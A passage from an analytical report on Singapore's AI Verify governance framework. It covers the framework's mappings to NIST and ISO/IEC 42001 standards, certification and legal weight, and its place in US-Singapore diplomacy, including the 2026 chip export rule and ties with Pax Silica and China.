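The AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* describes the same mapping as a step towards harmonising frameworks "to reduce industry's cost to meet multiple requirements". The ISO mapping is meant to let companies demonstrate alignment with the standard "without onerous cost". In May 2025 the Foundation said the Generative AI Profile mapping would make it easier for businesses to meet their "AI safety obligations" in both countries. "Obligations" is an odd word, since AI Verify and the Profile are both voluntary.

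None of these statements includes a figure or an example of a company that saved money. The Foundation invites companies to use AI Verify for the shared outcomes and report back. Its feedback form has six sets of questions, one of which includes a question about whether the testing took long. But none of the questions cover NIST, ISO or duplicated work, so even many responses might not show whether the crosswalks save anything.

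There is some evidence of demand. Thirteen Singaporean and US organisations, including Google, OpenAI, Grab and the AI Verify Foundation, attended a government roundtable alongside the 2023 announcement. According to MDDI, they agreed that reducing fragmentation among AI frameworks was important. This shows companies saw a problem, but the roundtable took place too early to show whether the crosswalk had solved it.

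The claim that the mapping saves work would be fairly easy to test. Several companies could prepare for ISO/IEC 42001, some with the table and some without it, and record their hours. To test the table's accuracy, several experts could map the same items independently and compare their answers.

### What a company can reuse

Most of the possible saving comes from reusing evidence. For example, the insurer's contract with its supplier can support Accountability 9.7.1 in AI Verify, control A.10.2 in ISO/IEC 42001 and subcategory Govern 6.1 in the AI RMF. Test results, data records, system logs and training records can also be reused if they cover the right system and are recent enough.

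The insurer could send one contract to two reviewers without a crosswalk. The table saves the insurer the time spent finding out where the contract is relevant, but only if the numbers are right. A large company with an experienced compliance team might save very little. A small company that has never read ISO/IEC 42001 could save more, though it is also less likely to notice a bad match.

Companies can also reuse existing certifications in AI Verify. Under Data Governance 8.3.1, the AI Verify Foundation accepts certifications as evidence and gives recognised data governance standards from ISO and NIST as examples. A company that already holds a relevant certificate may therefore complete that part of AI Verify quickly. An ISO auditor has no similar reason to accept a "Yes" in AI Verify, because the company gave that answer itself.

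### Certification and tester accreditation

A certification body audits a company's management system before issuing an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and an accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent to do these audits. Neither body uses AI Verify's crosswalks to make its decision.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets the requirements for certification bodies. *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, from ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales, describes requirements on skills, independence, confidentiality and process. The skills include auditing, ethics, law and technical knowledge of AI.

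Certification began before this standard was ready. Tesseract Academy says the gap was about 19 months and that accreditors used earlier, more general requirements in that period. Early certificates still have some value, but a buyer should ask when the certification body gained its accreditation. The buyer should also ask for the Statement of Applicability, since the certificate alone won't show which controls the company excluded.

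The Singapore Accreditation Council began accepting certification bodies into its ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation programme on 17 February 2025, according to its *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025). It assessed them against a general standard for certifiers and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, and planned to switch to the published version. Singapore therefore supports ISO certification separately from AI Verify, which suggests that it doesn't regard one as a substitute for the other.

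The AI Verify Foundation's AI Tester Accreditation Programme, launched in 2026, accredits firms that test AI systems. To qualify, a firm must have technical competence in the testing services it offers, operational readiness, financial sustainability and good standing. An insurer that hires an accredited tester gets a more credible test report, which it could use as evidence for ISO/IEC 42001 control A.6.2.4 on verification and validation. Neither the insurer nor its model becomes accredited, and the insurer still needs a separate audit for an ISO certificate.

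### Legal weight

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation note in the 2025 edition of AI Verify that it is not an authoritative statement of the law. A crosswalk cannot change its legal status, although a legislature can make a voluntary framework legally binding.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 gives a defence to a company that discovers a violation through its own internal review and otherwise substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised AI risk framework. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, named both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 in a similar defence, but the legislature postponed the Act in 2025 before it took effect. State AI laws change quickly, so a company should check the text in force before relying on either defence.

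The Texas law could make the 2025 table more valuable than the other two, because a company could use it to organise AI Verify evidence under the Profile's actions. The company would still have to prove that it had taken those actions, and a Yes on one of AI Verify's broad checks would be weak proof. A company might also argue that AI Verify is a recognised framework, but the law doesn't name it.

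### The case for a shared vocabulary

Supporters can reply that this standard is too strict. The tables can be useful even though they were never agreements by one country to accept another's assessments. If a Singapore office reports on "Accountability 9.7.1" and its US parent asks about "Govern 6.1", a table helps the two teams see that they are both talking about suppliers.

Wael William Diab, who chairs the committee behind ISO/IEC 42001, makes a similar case on the AI Verify Foundation's website, where he says the ISO mapping advances global harmonisation "in a practical way". He has an interest in wider use of his committee's standard, and he gives no evidence about costs. But the argument for a common vocabulary is still good and doesn't depend on the tables being precise.

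The changes to AI Verify itself are better evidence that companies save compliance work. Accountability 9.12.1 now covers both an inventory of AI systems and the resources they use, in language close to NIST's and ISO's. A company that completes this check properly will have a record it can use for NIST's Govern 1.6 and much of ISO/IEC 42001's A.4, even if nobody there has read the crosswalks.

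## The mappings in Singapore's AI diplomacy with the United States and others

Singapore and the United States decided to align their AI frameworks before publishing them. In October 2021, the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and Singapore's trade minister, Gan Kim Yong, signed the Partnership for Growth and Innovation, an economic cooperation agreement that includes digital trade. A month later, they named "interoperability of AI governance frameworks" as an aim in *U.S.-Singapore Partnership for Growth and Innovation* (2021), from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry. IMDA launched the AI Verify pilot six months later, and NIST released the AI RMF in January 2023.

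### From the trade partnership to the 2023 table

The work then moved forward in small steps:

- March 2022: the US Department of Commerce and IMDA promised to organise "mapping exercises" with companies from both countries. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, said companies could expect to deploy AI across borders more easily, according to *Joint Press Release on New Collaborations* (2022), from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry.
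- October 2022: at the Partnership's first annual dialogue, officials put interoperable AI frameworks on their plan for 2023, as the U.S. Department of Commerce (2022) reported.
- June 2023: by the second annual dialogue, NIST and IMDA had started the joint mapping, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2023).
- October 2023: the two agencies published the table.

FPF credits the table to this Partnership, but the two governments announced it at a higher-level event, the first US-Singapore Critical and Emerging Technology (CET) Dialogue, held in Washington on 12 October 2023. The dialogue covered AI and five other areas, including defence innovation and quantum technology. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, co-chaired it, and the heads of NIST and IMDA both attended, according to the White House's *Upgrading the U.S.-Singapore Strategic Technology Partnership* (2023).

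MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry, called the table the first joint mapping that either government had completed with another government. NIST had already published a comparison of the AI RMF with the OECD's AI recommendation and the proposed EU AI Act in January 2023, but that was its own work, not a joint mapping.

In *U.S.-Singapore Critical and Emerging Technology Dialogue* (2023), from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the governments also said they intended to launch an AI Governance Group to advance shared principles and exchange information. The group was to complement AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House and a possible international code of conduct.

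Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Splunk represented the United States at the business roundtable held alongside the Dialogue, and seven organisations represented Singapore. They welcomed the prospect of joint work on international standards, secure data flows and regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new technology under a regulator's supervision.

The governments came closest to recognising each other's assessments when they planned to explore reciprocal certification for AI professionals, which would have covered people rather than AI systems. The plan does not appear in the main joint statements of 2024.

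### The promises of 2024

Raimondo and Teo met again in Singapore on 5 June 2024. Their departments issued *U.S.-Singapore Shared Principles and Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024), in which they promised to map the two countries' frameworks for generative AI to each other. Neither framework was ready, as NIST's Generative AI Profile came out the next month and the AI Verify edition that covers generative AI came out almost a year after that.

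The shared principles look a lot like AI Verify's. The list includes explainability, reproducibility, data governance and most of the other headings in Singapore's framework, but it replaces human agency and oversight with "human-AI configuration", a NIST term, and adds inclusivity. The departments describe the items as internationally recognised principles, so the United States probably conceded very little to Singapore by listing them.

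The Partnership held its own ministerial meeting on the same day. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *United States Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo and Singapore Deputy Prime Minister* (2024), the ministers credited the CET Dialogue with bringing "high-level attention" to the Partnership's projects. This fits the history of the first table, which began as a trade project and got its publicity from the Dialogue.

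The second CET Dialogue took place in Singapore on 31 July 2024. According to *Second U.S. - Singapore Critical and Emerging Technology Dialogue* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, its AI agenda included:

- extending the mapping to generative AI, as promised in June;
- exploring common guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and common benchmarks;
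- working together in international standards bodies such as ISO;
- a meeting of scientists from the two countries' AI safety institutes that September.

Singapore and the United States also concluded a roadmap for the digital economy. *Singapore and the US announce conclusion of a Digital Economic Cooperation Roadmap* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, describes it as a foundation for further collaboration. The two governments planned to hold the next Dialogue in the United States in 2025.

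### The Dialogue and the Governance Group after 2024

The generative AI table came out in May 2025, ten months after the second Dialogue and four months after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president.

The third Dialogue doesn't seem to have happened. The governments promptly published long statements after each of the first two, but neither appears to have published one for a third. Teo visited Washington on 12 and 13 November 2026 and met Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, and Christopher Landau, the Deputy Secretary of State. Garekar's report on the visit, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (2026), doesn't mention the CET Dialogue.

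In June 2024 the Department of Commerce described the AI Governance Group as established and referred to "ongoing work" there. This seems to be the last official reference to the group, since the AI section of the July fact sheet doesn't mention it. Neither government appears to have published a membership list, an agenda or any output. The group probably lapsed along with the Dialogue, though officials may still meet quietly.

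### Pax Silica

Since late 2025 the most visible US-Singapore cooperation on AI has been about supply chains. On 12 December 2025 Singapore joined the first summit of Pax Silica, a US-led coalition that aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips, energy and AI infrastructure. Singapore signed the coalition's declaration. *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, describes the declaration as non-binding.

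Singapore was one of the first seven signatories of the Pax Silica declaration and the only one from Southeast Asia (Ang, *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*, 2025). By August 2026, the declaration had 25 signatories (ITIF, *Pax Silica Timeline*, 2026).

The coalition has also dealt with AI policy. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI in June 2026, committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A voluntary framework such as AI Verify is compatible with that position, but having no framework would be too.

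Washington has also raised its expectations of members. In a draft letter to them, it called signing "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", CNA reported in *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026).

### The November 2026 chip rule

Membership didn't protect Singapore from US export controls. On 16 November 2026 the US Department of Commerce announced that exporters would need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. The department said these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there might end up serving China (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*).

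US companies that operate data centres in the five countries are exempt from the licence requirement, as AsiaOne reported in *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). A Singaporean cloud company therefore needs a licence that an American competitor in the same city does not need.

The rule followed months of tension over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company accused of buying Nvidia chips and diverting them to China. US officials inspected the company on site in June 2025, with Singapore's help. Singapore's home affairs ministry later complained that it had received little help from the US in its own investigation.

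On 17 November, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to facilitate more US checks, though he said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. He also said most of the advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. According to 2025 figures given by Tham, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's global revenue from chip sales, but only 1% of the chips were used there.

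On the same day, Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the US undersecretary in charge of export controls. They agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access", which would let Singapore's users keep getting advanced US technology. Neither government had announced the terms by early December.

On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, said Washington wanted Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". He explained that governments need to know where a chip is and who can use it from abroad (Garekar, 2026, *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*).

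### Do governance frameworks figure in the talks?

AI Verify, the AI RMF and the crosswalks don't appear in the published accounts of the November meetings or of Helberg's briefing. Private talks could have covered them, but the frameworks would probably have added little, because "trusted" in AI Verify concerns how a company tests, documents and oversees an AI system, while in the chip talks it concerns who owns the hardware, who rents it and whether the computing power reaches China.

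A Singaporean cloud company applying for a licence to import chips could have a perfect AI Verify report for its customer-service chatbot and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A US official could not learn from either document whether a Chinese company was using the chips remotely. A company could also account for every chip and customer while renting capacity to developers who never test their models for bias.

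NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, which also issued the chip rule, so the separation isn't due to distance between agencies. The department seems to treat AI governance and export controls as unrelated problems, which is reasonable given their different purposes.

Governance is still part of the wider relationship. In May 2026 Helberg hosted the first meeting of AI ministers from the United States and ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. They discussed cooperation on AI governance, including how a US programme to promote AI exports could support ASEAN members' policies, according to WTO Center's *US, ASEAN hold first ministerial meeting on artificial intelligence* (2026). In these talks, governance appears as an aid to selling American technology.

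### Japan and Korea

Singapore was the first government to complete a mapping with NIST, but others soon followed. NIST's public list includes these five documents from its work with Asian governments and institutions:

| Partner | Document mapped | NIST document | Date | Listed provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | AI Verify | AI RMF | October 2023 | NIST |
| Japan | AI Guidelines for Business (terminology) | AI RMF | April 2024 | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
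| Japan | AI Guidelines for Business (concepts) | AI RMF | September 2024 | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
| Korea | Guidebook for Development of Trustworthy AI | AI RMF | December 2024 | Korea's TTA, a standards body |
| Singapore | AI Verify | Generative AI Profile | May 2025 | Singapore / IMDA |

Japan compared the terms first and the concepts later. This different order was useful because so many matches depend on wording.

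Of the three, only Singapore has a mapping to the Generative AI Profile, and only Singapore has a listed mapping from after Trump's return to office. So its work with NIST has lasted longest, though this conclusion depends on a single table from 2025.

### ASEAN and ISO/IEC

Singapore has also worked on shared rules within ASEAN, which endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in 2024 while Singapore chaired the group's digital ministers' meetings. In their June 2024 fact sheet, the US and Singaporean departments offered to support the guide and share what they had learned with the region. Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027, and the US State Department has said it wants to advance shared digital priorities through that chairmanship.

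Singapore needed American agreement less for its ISO/IEC work. The AI Verify Foundation published its ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk in June 2024, a month before the two governments promised at the second CET Dialogue to cooperate in standards bodies. That crosswalk may matter more than a mapping to a US framework for a company that sells in many countries, since no single country owns the standard.

### China

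On 18 November 2026, the day after Teo met Kessler, IMDA met China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, in Beijing. According to the regulator's one-paragraph notice, *中国—新加坡人工智能治理交流会议在京举行* (2026), department heads discussed governance policy and standards, safety risks and international cooperation, and agreed to deepen their cooperation on AI governance. The notice doesn't mention a crosswalk.

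China has also invited Singapore to join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it proposed. In September 2026 Singapore was still considering the invitation, and ASEAN had no common position on that organisation or Pax Silica, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026).

So the agency that worked with NIST on the AI Verify mapping can discuss similar subjects with Beijing in the same week as the chip talks with Washington. Governance is probably one of the easier AI topics to discuss with both governments, because comparing policies doesn't require Singapore to hand over technology or choose a supplier.

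Singapore has also looked for smaller partners. Teo mentioned that Singapore, Norway and Finland had recently called for practical steps on issues such as reporting AI safety incidents, as Ng (2026) reported in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. In October 2026 the government signed an agreement with Anthropic on technical exchanges with Singapore's AI safety and assurance institutions.

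### Durable technical work or cheap symbols?

The 2025 table is the main evidence for seeing the mappings as durable technical work. Officials promised it under Biden, and it came out under Trump, even though the CET Dialogue had apparently stopped. IMDA and NIST had also spent two years in routine trade meetings getting from a general aim to the first table. Projects like this can survive a change of government because they are cheap and few politicians have a reason to cancel them.

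But one table is weak evidence that the cooperation will last. The agencies may have done much of the work before January 2025, and it isn't clear how much NIST contributed after that. Neither agency seems to have announced another mapping since. NIST's publication of the revised AI RMF will be a better test, because someone will then have to decide whether to update the 2023 table.

There is also a good case that the mappings were symbolic. They gave ministers something finished to announce, required little of either government and committed neither to anything. MDDI even said the first table had made the frameworks "interoperable". When Singapore wanted something valuable from Washington in November 2026, it offered inspections of chip users, and the published accounts don't suggest that its record on AI governance earned it any exemption.

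The chip rule shows that the mappings did not get Singapore special treatment on exports. But nobody had promised that a crosswalk would secure access to chips, and the risk of smuggling has little to do with how well a country's companies document their models. The mappings could still be useful to the companies that read them.

Ministers and the US national security adviser took part in the event that launched the 2023 table. The much more detailed 2025 table seems to have come out with little more than a news item and an entry on NIST's website. The agencies would have had little reason to do the extra work for a smaller audience if the only purpose were symbolic. Diplomacy was probably a large part of the reason for the first table, while the second looks more like the work of officials finishing what they had promised.
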